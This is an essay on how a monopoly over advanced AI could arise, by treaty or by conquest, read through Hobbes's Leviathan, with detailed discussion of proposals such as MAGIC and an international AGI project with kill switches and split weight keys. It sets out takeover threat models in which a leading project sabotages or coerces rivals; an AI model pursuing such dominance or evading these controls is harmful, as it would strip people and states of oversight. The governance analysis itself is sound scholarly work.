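# AI monopoly by agreement or by conquest

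## What an AI monopoly is, and two ways one could arise

An AI monopoly is sole effective control over the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), together with the power to stop anyone else from developing it. Nobody holds one in late 2026, and several leading companies compete within and across national borders. A monopoly could arise in two ways. The developers, or the states behind them, could agree to put their work under one authority, or one of them could become strong enough to halt the rest.

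The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) made a similar distinction between states that begin when people agree with one another to set up a ruler and states that begin when a victor takes power and the defeated submit. Applying this distinction to AI raises the question of whether the origin of an AI monopoly still matters once the monopoly exists.

### The technology

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Definitions vary slightly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term only for AI that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. The paper suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

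An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. AI systems help engineers build a better system, which then helps more with the next one. This feedback loop can also include hardware, if AI improves chips and the factories that make them. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

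Anyone with a copy of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it. That makes a lead in AI easier to steal than a lead in battleships. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists stealing weights among the drastic steps that excluded countries might take if they feared one AI project was about to rule them.

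AI was advancing quickly in late 2026. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd 2026) recounts that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. They built on an approach that human mathematicians had started, and wrote 616,000 lines of code that let a computer check every step. AI engineering now relies so heavily on AI coding agents that Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers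 maintain that it has arrived.

### What counts as an AI monopoly

An AI monopoly, as the term is used here, requires the power to stop others from building rival systems, which a large market share alone does not provide. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, that finds the recipe for human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, so others have little reason to write their own version. OpenMind comes to dominate the AI market much as Google dominated search. But nothing in the story prevents a competitor from building a rival system, so OpenMind does not have an AI monopoly.

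Regulation of many developers also falls short of a monopoly, but for a different reason. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI the way the United States regulates aviation, where a federal agency must approve the design of each new aircraft before it enters service. The agency can block a design, but it builds no aircraft itself, and the manufacturers go on competing under its rules.

Under a ban, nobody develops the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for such a ban, which would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have worked out how to build it safely. By the time the paper appeared, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, had signed a statement calling for this kind of prohibition.

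A ban needs someone to enforce it, and it can become an AI monopoly if the enforcers keep an AI programme of their own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers winding a ban down by having the signatories create a single global project while everyone outside it stays under the old restrictions. The ban would become a monopoly on the day that project started work. An arrangement is a monopoly rather than a ban if someone is still developing the most capable AI and can keep everyone else from doing the same.

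An AI monopoly need not be a world government either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a definition in which a singleton can prevent "any threats to its own existence and supremacy" and controls the major features of its domain. A project could hold an AI monopoly and leave taxes, borders and courts to existing states. But Forethought argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world, and so become a de facto government without being formally established as one. Forethought treats this as one of several possibilities, and its likelihood depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is.

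### Hobbes on how states begin

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes begins with people who have no government. He argues that they are roughly equal in the way that matters, because the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Since they are equally able, they have equal hope of getting what they want. So when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and neither can rely on the other to hold back. The most reasonable protection is to move first and master as many others as possible. Even people who would be content to live within modest bounds have to do this, since those who only defend themselves do not last long.

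Philosophers call this condition the state of nature. Hobbes calls it war, by which he means a known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not just a shower or two.

Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this. He found a better example in kings, who at all times face one another "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar fear in a race between the United States and China. Each side has a reason to hurry, largely regardless of what it would prefer, because its rival might reach superintelligence first and take over.

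On Hobbes's account, rivals in this position could not rely on each other's promises to stop. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights, and a covenant as a contract in which at least one party has to trust the other to perform later. If both are to perform later and no power can compel them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void, because whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow. As Hobbes writes a few chapters later, "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". Two AI laboratories that promised each other a pause, with no one able to enforce it, would have made a covenant of this kind.

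Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign, a person or assembly whom all the members authorize to act for them and whom none of them may judge. Each member in effect agrees with every other to give up the right of self-government to this ruler, on condition that the other does the same. An alliance for a single war is not enough, because allies fall out once the common enemy is gone. Hobbes calls the people united in this way a commonwealth, or Leviathan, after the biblical monster.

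Hobbes says sovereign power arises in two ways. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree among themselves to submit to a ruler, confident that he will protect them against everyone else. In a commonwealth by acquisition, the ruler gains power by force. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes writes that people whose lives and liberty are already in the ruler's hands authorize all his actions "for fear of death, or bonds". The clearest example is war, where the victor spares the defeated on condition that they submit. Hobbes also holds that the sovereign has the same rights in both kinds of commonwealth.

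### Two scenarios

An AI monopoly arises by agreement when developers or states that could have continued separately accept a common authority. It arises by conquest when one developer or state becomes strong enough to stop the others, with or without violence.

In scenario A, several states with leading AI programmes sign a treaty. They set up a single joint project, hand over their chips, their researchers and the weights of their best models, and close their own programmes. Inspectors make sure that nobody starts a new one. Each state knew when it signed that it could have carried on alone.

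In scenario B, several projects compete without a treaty, and one automates its own research a little before the others do. Within months its systems are so much better that it can sabotage its rivals, persuade their backers to withdraw or threaten their governments. It uses this advantage to force the other projects to shut down.

Versions of both stories appear in published work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contains a proposal close to A. It treats the AI race as a coordination failure that persists partly because there are so many players, and it suggests removing that cause by moving all transformative AI development into one project, "a heavily regulated monopoly or international consortium". The same paper says that nations struggle to make credible commitments when military advantage is at stake, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes the coordination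 needed for a global project as perhaps unprecedented. For B, Forethought describes a scenario, which it labels speculative, in which a first project disarms every other military power without bloodshed and prevents others from developing superintelligence "through sabotage, persuasion or force". In the terms of international relations, Rendall and colleagues say that a state with such a decisive advantage could move the world from anarchy, in which no one stands above the states, to hierarchy.

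A real case would probably mix the two scenarios. For example, states might sign the treaty in A because they expected B. In B, the losers have stopped, but the scenario doesn't specify whether they have also promised to obey, which Hobbes requires for a commonwealth by acquisition.

### Leviathan in writing about AI

This literature often invokes Hobbes's Leviathan but much less often discusses the two ways he thought one could arise. Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan" of 2023 is one early use. Hendrycks worries that many AI agents, each pursuing its own goals, would end up in a free-for-all like the state of nature. Hendrycks proposes an institution in which cooperating AIs, with help from people, band together against any agent that tries to dominate, and delegate their power to the group in exchange for protection and order. The model comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued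 that human groups keep would-be tyrants down by combining against them. Hendrycks acknowledges that the arrangement works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and that power often does become concentrated.

In Hobbes's terms, Hendrycks's Leviathan is a commonwealth by institution, meant to prevent a conquest. It is not an AI monopoly, because its members are AI agents and many different groups could still develop AI.

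Others have drawn on Hobbes differently. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) turned his political remedies into changes to reinforcement learning, a method that trains software agents by reward, to get the agents to cooperate. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", through surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", as states lose legitimacy to private actors with AGI. Their worry is about how strong government will be, which can arise however the government began. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, discuss consent and compare Hobbes with four other social contract theorists, but their list of kinds of consent uses him to represent explicit contracting, which leaves out the defeated who submit to a victor.

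In one case the two origins seem to be combined. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) describes a simulation in which AI agents leave the state of nature by forming relations of obedience, one pair at a time, until one agent is sovereign and all the others obey it, directly or through a chain of superiors. The paper calls each of these relations a social contract, but one agent yielding to one superior looks less like Hobbes's covenant of everyone with everyone than like his other case, where people submit individually to someone with power over them.

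*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, comes closest to drawing this distinction. It describes an "AI Leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that enforces a monopoly on developing transformative AI. The first developer to succeed might create it alone, or several developers might create it voluntarily to escape the dangers of competition. The post cites Bertrand Russell as a precedent for the first route. He suggested after Hiroshima that the United States use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to insist on disarmament elsewhere, by war if necessary. The post notes that a first mover could avoid the difficulties of coordination, but otherwise it assesses the Leviathan as a single option with one set of dangers, however it arises.

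A comparison of A and B has to settle whether an AI monopoly really is a single option, and that depends on three questions. The first is who has a right to rule. This kind of legitimacy is different from having the power to rule or ruling well, so the winner in B might govern admirably and still have no right to. The second is which arrangement would last, since the founders in A may come to regret their treaty and the losers in B may never accept their defeat. The third is how the ruler would treat everyone else once no rival was left to restrain it. These questions don't cover whether the world should have an AI monopoly at all, and someone who would refuse both A and B can still think one of them is worse.

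## Hobbes's argument that conquest and agreement give the same rights

Hobbes thought that a conqueror could have the same right to rule as a ruler whom people had chosen. If he was correct, and if his reasoning carries over to AI, the winner in scenario B could have as much right to govern as the joint project in scenario A. He gives two arguments, one about promises people make out of fear and one about the powers any ruler needs to keep the peace. But he also held that winning a war gives the victor no right to obedience until the losers submit.

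### The two covenants

In Hobbes's commonwealth by institution, the future subjects promise one another to accept whatever ruler the majority chooses, and then they vote. The result also binds those who voted against it, because by joining the meeting they tacitly agreed to accept it. Anyone who stayed away must either submit too or remain in the state of nature, where others may kill him without injustice.

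The promise has two parts, called alienation and authorization in the lecturer's notes for a Pomona College course, *Hobbes's Social Contract*. Through alienation, subjects give up the liberty to ignore the ruler's commands. Through authorization, they make the ruler their representative, so whatever the ruler does counts as their own act.

The sovereign promises nothing in return, and Hobbes argues that no such promise could work. Before the covenant, the people are not a single body that a ruler could bargain with, so he would have to make a separate covenant with each of them. Those covenants would become void once he held power, because each subject would already have authorized any act he complained of. And if subjects disagreed about whether the ruler had broken his terms, no judge could settle the dispute and they would be back to fighting. Hobbes concludes that subjects can never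 claim that the ruler has forfeited his position.

In a commonwealth by acquisition, the losers make their promise to the ruler himself. They promise, in words or by some other clear sign, that as long as he leaves them their lives and the liberty of their bodies, he may use both as he pleases. They can do this one at a time or as a group, by majority vote, and need not promise one another anything. The Pomona notes call the covenant among subjects horizontal and the covenant with a conqueror vertical.

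### The argument from fear

The obvious complaint is that a promise at sword-point does not count. Hobbes's answer, in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, has five steps, though he leaves the fourth unstated:

1. Where no law forbids it, a promise that someone makes out of fear is binding.
2. Fear is the motive in both kinds of commonwealth. People who choose a ruler are afraid of one another, and people who submit to a conqueror are afraid of him.
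3. If fear made promises void, nobody in either kind of commonwealth would have a duty to obey.
4. But people in some commonwealths do have a duty to obey.
5. So fear does not make promises void, and submission to a conqueror binds as firmly as an agreement among equals.

Hobbes defends the first step in chapter 14 with examples. A man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life owes the money because he has received his life. A weaker prince who signs a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear has to keep it. Even a robbery victim who promises the thief money for his freedom owes it until the civil law releases him. Hobbes's general rule is that people may lawfully promise out of fear to do anything they could lawfully do without the promise, and they must then do it.

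Hobbes adds that a fear someone already had when making a promise cannot excuse breaking it, since it did not prevent the promise. Only a new reason for fear can excuse that, such as a sign that the other side won't do its part.

The examples rest on an unusual view of freedom. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21, Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles. On this view, a man who throws his goods overboard because he fears the ship will sink still does so willingly, and could have refused. Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, finds that Hobbes took much of this view from Aristotle, and argues that it survives the most common objections.

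Submission also avoids part of the problem with the two laboratories' promise to pause, where neither side could safely go first. A victor who spares his enemy has gone first, and he can enforce the rest of the bargain himself. The loser still has to trust the victor to keep sparing him, but this requires much less trust than an agreement among a group of equals.

Hobbes says that a promise not to defend oneself against force is void, whatever the motive for making it. A subject can tell the ruler "kill me if I disobey", but cannot promise not to resist being killed. This limit applies whether the ruler gained power by agreement or by conquest.

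### The argument from what peace requires

Hobbes holds that a conqueror has the same rights as a ruler chosen by agreement, neither fewer because of how he won nor more because the losers were in no position to bargain. This does not follow from both covenants being binding, since two binding covenants could still create rulers with different powers.

In chapter 18, Hobbes reasons from the purpose of government, which is peace and defence. Whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, so the sovereign must judge what threatens the peace, including which opinions people may spread. The sovereign also makes the rules of property, decides disputes, raises taxes, chooses officials, rewards and punishes, and decides on war. Hobbes calls these rights inseparable because each depends on others. Without someone to decide disputes, for instance, property rules protect nobody, and people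 go back to protecting themselves.

These rights don't depend on how the ruler gained power, so in chapter 20 Hobbes gives the conqueror all of them. He imagines a king who rules one nation by its consent and another by conquest. If the king demands more from the second because he conquered it, Hobbes argues, he misunderstands his position, since he is either absolute over both nations or not sovereign at all.

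Other rights rest on authorization. Hobbes says that subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of injustice or punish him, because they have authorized everything he does and nobody can do himself an injustice. A conqueror's subjects have also authorized all his actions, so the same is true of them. Hobbes accepts that this holds even when a sovereign kills an innocent subject. King David wronged God by having Uriah killed, but he did Uriah no injustice, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

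Hobbes's argument from peace is the easier of the two to apply to AI. Suppose that peace requires one authority able to inspect every large computing cluster and shut down any rival project. Peace would require that authority whether it began with a treaty or with sabotage, so the authority would have the same rights in A and in B.

Hobbes thought that a state with divided power was heading for civil war. The Pomona notes include some evidence for this from the political scientist Juan Linz, who observed in 1990 that, apart from the United States, only Chile had kept a presidential constitution running fairly undisturbed for a century and a half, and Chilean democracy then broke down in the 1970s. When a president and a legislature can both say that the voters chose them, nobody has the authority to settle a serious quarrel between them. This is a reason to avoid two rival bodies with equal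 claims to speak for the people, but it falls well short of showing that someone must have unlimited power. Parliamentary systems avoid the problem without a Hobbesian monarch.

Hobbes would answer that every real state has a sovereign somewhere, even if its citizens don't recognize one. Malcolm (2016) explains in *Thomas Hobbes* that, on this view, an assembly with the right to limit a king is the true sovereign and the king is its minister. In scenario A, if the founders of a joint project could together overrule or dissolve it, they would jointly be the sovereign, rather than the project. So the rights that Hobbes gives equally to both kinds of ruler might belong to a council of states in A and to a single company or government in B.

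### Why victory alone gives no right

Hobbes holds that the victor's right comes from the loser's covenant. In his view, people have only those obligations that arise from their own acts, and being beaten is not such an act. This contradicts the frequent accusation by his critics that he taught that might makes right.

In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines conquest as gaining the right of sovereignty by victory. By this definition, a man whom the victor kills is overcome but not conquered. A man whom the victor imprisons isn't conquered either, because he is still an enemy and may save himself if he can. A man is conquered only once he has promised obedience and received life and liberty in exchange.

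Chapter 20 makes the same distinction between a servant and a captive. The servant has promised not to run away or attack the master, and the master trusts him to move about freely. The captive sits in prison or works in chains while the captor decides what to do with him. Hobbes says that captives of this kind, whom he calls slaves, have no obligation at all, and may justly break out and kill the captor or carry him off. If a man pleads for mercy on the battlefield and the victor accepts his surrender without promising to spare his life, the victor has only put off deciding whether to kill him.

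Baumgold (2013), in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought*, traces this to Roman law, which explained slavery by the generals' custom of selling prisoners instead of killing them. Hobbes complained that the Romans used one word, *servus*, for all their captives, and he divided them by whether the master trusted them. Baumgold points out the awkward consequence that the victor, in deciding whom to trust with liberty, also seems to decide whether the loser has consented.

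For Hobbes, living openly under the victor's protection is enough to count as a promise of obedience. Ordinary subjects may submit once their means of living are inside the enemy's lines, but soldiers must wait until their own side can no longer keep an army in the field and supply them. Hobbes defends those who submit early on the ground that they give the enemy only part of what they own, while those who refuse lose everything to him and so help him more.

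All of these rules come from a link between protection and obedience. People obey in order to be safe, so their duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect them. This applies to a ruler the people chose just as it does to a conqueror. Hobbes also adds a law of nature that people must, in return, do what they can in wartime to protect the authority that protects them in peace.

Scenario B left open whether the losing projects had promised to obey, and for Hobbes the winner's right to rule them depends on that promise. If the winner wrecks its rivals' data centres and asks nothing of them, it has overcome them but not conquered them, and they may justly start again in secret. If they accept its terms and carry on under its protection, they have submitted to it.

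It is harder to say what bodily liberty would mean for a company or a state. Hobbes comes nearest to the question when he discusses defeated kings. If a king submits, his subjects owe obedience to the victor, but if the victor only holds him prisoner, they still owe it to the officials the king had appointed. By analogy, a government that keeps its courts and army but may not develop advanced AI looks like Hobbes's servant. A government looks more like his captive if the winner could switch off its power grid at any moment and its leaders sign whatever the winner gives them.

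### Objections

A promise to someone who is threatening you seems very different from a promise you make because someone else is threatening you, as a student noted in a Pomona College seminar on Hobbes. Villagers who hire a guard because they fear bandits are making an ordinary bargain, but it is extortion if the bandits themselves sell the protection. Hoye (2024), in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, finds the same difference in Hobbes's wording. People who institute a ruler fear everyone except the person they choose, so saying that they and the conquered both act from fear leaves out what distinguishes them.

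The course notes answer with the example of surrender in war. A losing army promises the people threatening to kill it that it will lay down its arms if they stop attacking. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for the army to use the truce for an ambush. The practice is also useful, because without it a losing army could only fight to the death. I think this shows that some promises made to the person threatening you are binding, but it doesn't show that a promise of unlimited obedience is. A surrendering army usually gets to go home, as the notes admit, while a conqueror's subjects remain under his rule.

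Hobbes also replies that in the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies, so a victor who threatens his enemy wrongs nobody, while a robber does wrong because he lives under laws. This reply works only if there is no justice before there is a state. It also limits how far the argument applies to AI. Two rival governments may be in a state of nature with each other, as Hobbes's kings were, but two companies in the same country live under its laws, and a court could cancel whatever one extorted from the other.

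Another student in the seminar reversed the argument. Hobbes reasons that an agreement among equals is valid and that submission to a conqueror is essentially the same, so submission is valid too. One could equally accept that the two are the same, but hold that submission at sword-point is invalid and conclude that the agreement among equals is also invalid. The state would then need some foundation other than consent, which is roughly what Hume later proposed.

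Logic alone can't decide between the two directions. Hobbes's best defence is that his first step has independent support. If fear voided promises, no peace treaty would bind the losing side, and no captor would have a reason to release a prisoner for a promised ransom. Those consequences are hard to accept, although someone could agree that ransoms and treaties bind and still deny that anyone can promise away their self-government in this way. Even if the student is right, the two origins have the same standing. Neither ruler has a right that comes from consent, and the signatories in scenario A can't claim to be better off than the losers in B merely because they signed.

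The vertical covenant causes a different problem. Hobbes said that a chosen ruler can't break the covenant because he isn't a party to it. But a conqueror seems to be a party, since he gives life and liberty in return for obedience. If he later takes them away, he seems to have broken the covenant.

Hobbes can reply that subjects who submit authorize all of the victor's actions, accepting them as their own. Hobbes says explicitly that this includes killing or chaining them if they disobey. They therefore have no standing to complain of a breach, and no judge could hear the complaint anyway. This keeps the two rulers' rights equal, but the conqueror then seems to give little in the bargain.

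The subjects' duty to obey can still end. If the victor puts them in chains, they become captives again and owe him nothing. If he can no longer protect them, their duty ends, as it would under a ruler they had chosen. Baumgold describes this as a form of accountability, in which subjects may switch their allegiance when a regime fails. They still can't hold the ruler to his terms. Being released from their duty helps them only while there is another protector to turn to or some chance of escape, and an AI monopoly might leave them neither.

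### How scholars read Hobbes

Hobbes was writing about a current political problem. In early 1649, England's revolutionaries executed King Charles I, abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords, and proclaimed a republic. Many of the king's opponents had not wanted this. In *Conquest and consent*, first published in 1972, Skinner writes that the new government needed a theory that was familiar enough for moderates and even royalists to accept, and that justified obeying a usurping government simply because it held power.

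The government also wanted an oath of allegiance, known as the Engagement. It demanded the oath from nearly every literate man in October 1649 and from every man over eighteen in January 1650 (McCarthy 2023, *Hobbes and Ecclesiastical Politics in the Conjuncture of the English Revolution*). The dispute over whether to swear, called the Engagement controversy, ran until about 1652, and *Leviathan* appeared in the middle of it. In the last chapter, Hobbes says he returned to conquest because he had learned from recent English books that people still didn't understand when a subject becomes obliged to a conqueror. After the monarchy came back, he claimed that *Leviathan* had persuaded a thousand gentlemen to obey the government of the day with a clear conscience.

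This history favours reading Hobbes as a theorist of de facto power who thought people owe obedience to whoever actually protects them. Readers at the time took the book as a defence of the Engagement. Howard Warrender, who valued Hobbes for his philosophical system, objected that Skinner's approach tied the theory too closely to its time. The link between protection and obedience also seems to be older than the controversy, since Baumgold reports Kinch Hoekstra's finding that it was in Hobbes's political theory from the start.

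Malcolm defends the consent reading. He argues that consent separates obeying an authority from giving in to mere power, and that Hobbes requires it in both kinds of commonwealth. This shocked many of Hobbes's royalist friends, because it meant discarding divine right and most of the other usual defences of monarchy.

Hoekstra thinks that Hobbes was a theorist of both consent and de facto power, and that the label depends on what counts as consent. Hobbes is a consent theorist throughout if consent can be tacit or attributed to people because of their situation, and otherwise he is a de facto theorist of a particular kind. This reading seems to fit the texts best, given how little Hobbes asks of people who submit. He even says that children consent to their parents' rule. *Of Mushrooms and Method*, an essay on history and the family in Hobbes, objects that young children can't consent in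 any plausible sense. Baumgold largely agrees with Hoekstra but puts trust, rather than tacit consent, at the centre of the relationship between ruler and subject.

Other scholars look for the source of obligation outside the covenant. Hoye places A. P. Martinich and Warrender among the readers who find moral foundations in reason, natural law or God that exist before any sovereign does. If they are right, people have a duty to keep their word to a conqueror for reasons the conqueror did not create.

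Scholars also disagree about why Hobbes gave two accounts of how states begin. The Pomona lecturer takes acquisition to be the realistic account and institution to be an idealized one. People whose government began in conquest might suppose that a gentler beginning would have left them freer. On this reading, Hobbes includes the story of the peaceful meeting to show them that they would have handed over the same absolute power anyway.

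*Of Mushrooms and Method* goes further and argues that Hobbes never meant institution as a practical proposal. People as suspicious as the ones he describes would hardly gather long enough to vote. If they did, the new ruler would immediately need overwhelming force to stop the losing side from defecting, and it is hard to see where that force would come from. When Hobbes writes about history, by contrast, he describes large kingdoms, including England, France and Spain, growing out of small families through war. Scenario A faces a similar difficulty, because the joint project can't enforce the treaty until the states have handed over the chips and model weights it needs to do so. Its advantage over Hobbes's meeting is that its members are organized states that already have inspectors and armies.

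Hobbes wrote in *A Review, and Conclusion* that hardly any state began in a way that anyone could justify in good conscience. He therefore advised conquerors to ask for future obedience, not for approval of what they did to win. He argued that if the right of English kings depended on the justice of William the Conqueror's cause, any successful rebel with a good enough story could claim the same right. A developer that won scenario B and followed this advice would ask its former rivals to accept its rule but leave them free to think it should never have won.

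## Monopoly by agreement: joint projects and merged companies

Scenario A, in which states with leading AI programmes close them and open a joint one, is a monopoly by agreement. It has four parts:

1. Each party could have carried on alone.
2. The parties accept a common authority whose decisions bind them even when they disagree.
3. They close their separate efforts to build the most capable AI.
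4. The authority, or its members on its behalf, can stop outsiders from building rival systems.

Without the first part, the deal is closer to a surrender, since a laboratory that a rival is about to defeat has little left to give up. Without the second, the parties have an alliance. Without the third, they have rules for an industry that goes on competing, and without the fourth, they have one large developer among several. A few proposals have all four parts, or nearly all, but the agreements that companies and governments were discussing in late 2026 do not.

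### Concord and unity

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes an alliance from a common authority by asking why people can't live together peacefully without a government, as bees and ants do. Part of his answer is that a bee's own good is the same as the hive's, while people enjoy what they have mainly by comparing it with what others have. He adds that many people think they could govern better than whoever is governing, and that their attempts at reform lead to civil war. Since people agree only by covenant, and not by nature as bees do, he concludes that they need a common power to make the agreement last.

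Hobbes says that submitting to such a power is more than concord, because "it is a real unity of them all". In a concord, people with separate wills happen to agree for a while, whereas a unity has one will, and its members have authorized even the decisions they dislike.

Chapter 22 deals with leagues, which are covenants between parties who have no power above them to enforce the terms. A league holds only until one party has good reason to distrust another. Hobbes still calls leagues between states lawful, and profitable for as long as they last. He is much harsher about leagues among subjects of the same state, whom he suspects of plotting something because they could take their disputes to the sovereign. AI developers could form leagues of both kinds, since some of them answer to the same government and others don't.

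With AI, the difference between a league and a unity is clear when a member decides to leave. A state that leaves an alliance keeps its chips, researchers and model weights and can rejoin the race almost immediately, but one that has closed its programme and handed everything over has to start again from very little while inspectors watch. This is why the third part matters so much. Even so, a joint AI project would be a unity for only one purpose, and Hobbes, who thought a sovereign's powers were inseparable, would have doubted that it could last.

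### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and very pure version of a joint project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other advanced development. The argument for a monopoly is that if a system can become dangerous during training, inspecting it once it is finished is too late. Someone has to monitor the training and be able to abort it, which is much easier in one place than in many.

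The ban would limit the computing power used in training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, per run. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse anything larger, and would check that other members were doing the same. They would use export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment against states that stayed out or broke the rules. They might also keep a directory of chips. MAGIC therefore has the fourth part of the definition, because it would deny outsiders hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit, since developers need less computing power to reach the same capability as algorithms improve.

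Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was among the most capable in 2023. They would first try to match those models' abilities with designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they couldn't. The facility would be disconnected from the internet, and its scientists would sign non-compete clauses to keep them from taking their knowledge to another project. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would allow more variety in research but make secrets harder to keep. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, though far fewer people would see the most advanced work.

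The proposal sets aside whether any of this is politically feasible. Under it, the United States and a few other countries would first pass their own moratoriums and then build a treaty on them. The companies wouldn't agree to anything, since their governments would make large training runs illegal through ordinary legislation. This still counts as a monopoly by agreement, but the agreement is between states.

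### Intelsat for AGI

MAGIC has no voting rule, so it is hard to tell who would control it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more specific. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The note presents the whole idea as tentative and says that many of its details are probably wrong.

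The project would have nine founding states. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. China isn't a founder either, on the assumption that the United States would refuse. Both could become ordinary members, as could other countries and very large companies.

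Members would contribute money or services in exchange for shares. They could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model wasn't becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it. The existing companies would survive. The project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

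Forethought wants a monopoly mainly because a project with no close rival could slow down during an intelligence explosion. It argues that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. It also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for them. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed. These measures are chiefly meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

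According to the note, the United States would join because it would share the cost, attract foreign researchers, secure its chip supply and still control most of what happened. The note also lists threats other countries could make if the United States preferred to go alone.

### One vote

Suppose the project has trained a new model. Every country with more than 1% of the investment has a seat on the board of governors, which must decide whether to release the model and which company to buy chips from next.

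Voting power is proportional to shares. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders have 15% between them, and countries that keep to the project's rules have 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to later members. For simplicity, we can assume that the eight split their 15% equally, with just under 1.9% each, and that every share carries a vote.

Buying chips is an ordinary decision that needs a simple majority, so the United States can decide it alone with its 52% of the votes. Releasing a model is a major decision. In the main text of the proposal, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

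| Who votes to release the model | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Main text | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| The US and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The US, five other founders, and later members with 6% | 67.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| The US and later members with 15% | 67% | 1 | Fails | Passes |
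| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can veto the model's release but can't release it alone. Under the main text, any four of the other eight founders can also block the release together, although they own only 7.5% of the project. Under the draft treaty they can't, and the United States could release the model over the objections of all eight if enough later members supported the release.

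The assumption that every share votes matters because companies can buy shares but don't get votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the board left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would have the same proportion on the first day, before anyone had bought those shares, if the board left out unsold shares. In either case, the draft treaty would let it make every major decision by itself. Forethought probably doesn't intend this, since the note gives the United States 52% of the votes and mentions meaningful constraints on its power, but the treaty would need to specify how to count votes.

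### Who would be sovereign

The board has the best formal claim to be the sovereign, since it would decide on enforcement and on changes to the treaty. But Hobbes's subjects give up the right to judge their ruler, and a founder that can use a kill switch when it dislikes a decision has kept that right.

The United States would control ordinary business, host half the computing power and be able to block any proposal, but it couldn't release a model or change the AI's basic values without support from others. On Malcolm's reading of Hobbes, this would make the United States the board's minister, like a king whom an assembly can limit. But the board couldn't dismiss it as it could an ordinary minister, because taking away its powers would mean amending the treaty, and an amendment needs American votes.

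Probably nobody would be sovereign as long as the safeguards worked. In a serious quarrel, each side could stop the other but not give it orders. Hobbes warned against dividing power this way, but Forethought wants it divided to keep superintelligence out of any one country's hands. If the kill switches and the encryption failed, the United States would be the obvious candidate to take over.

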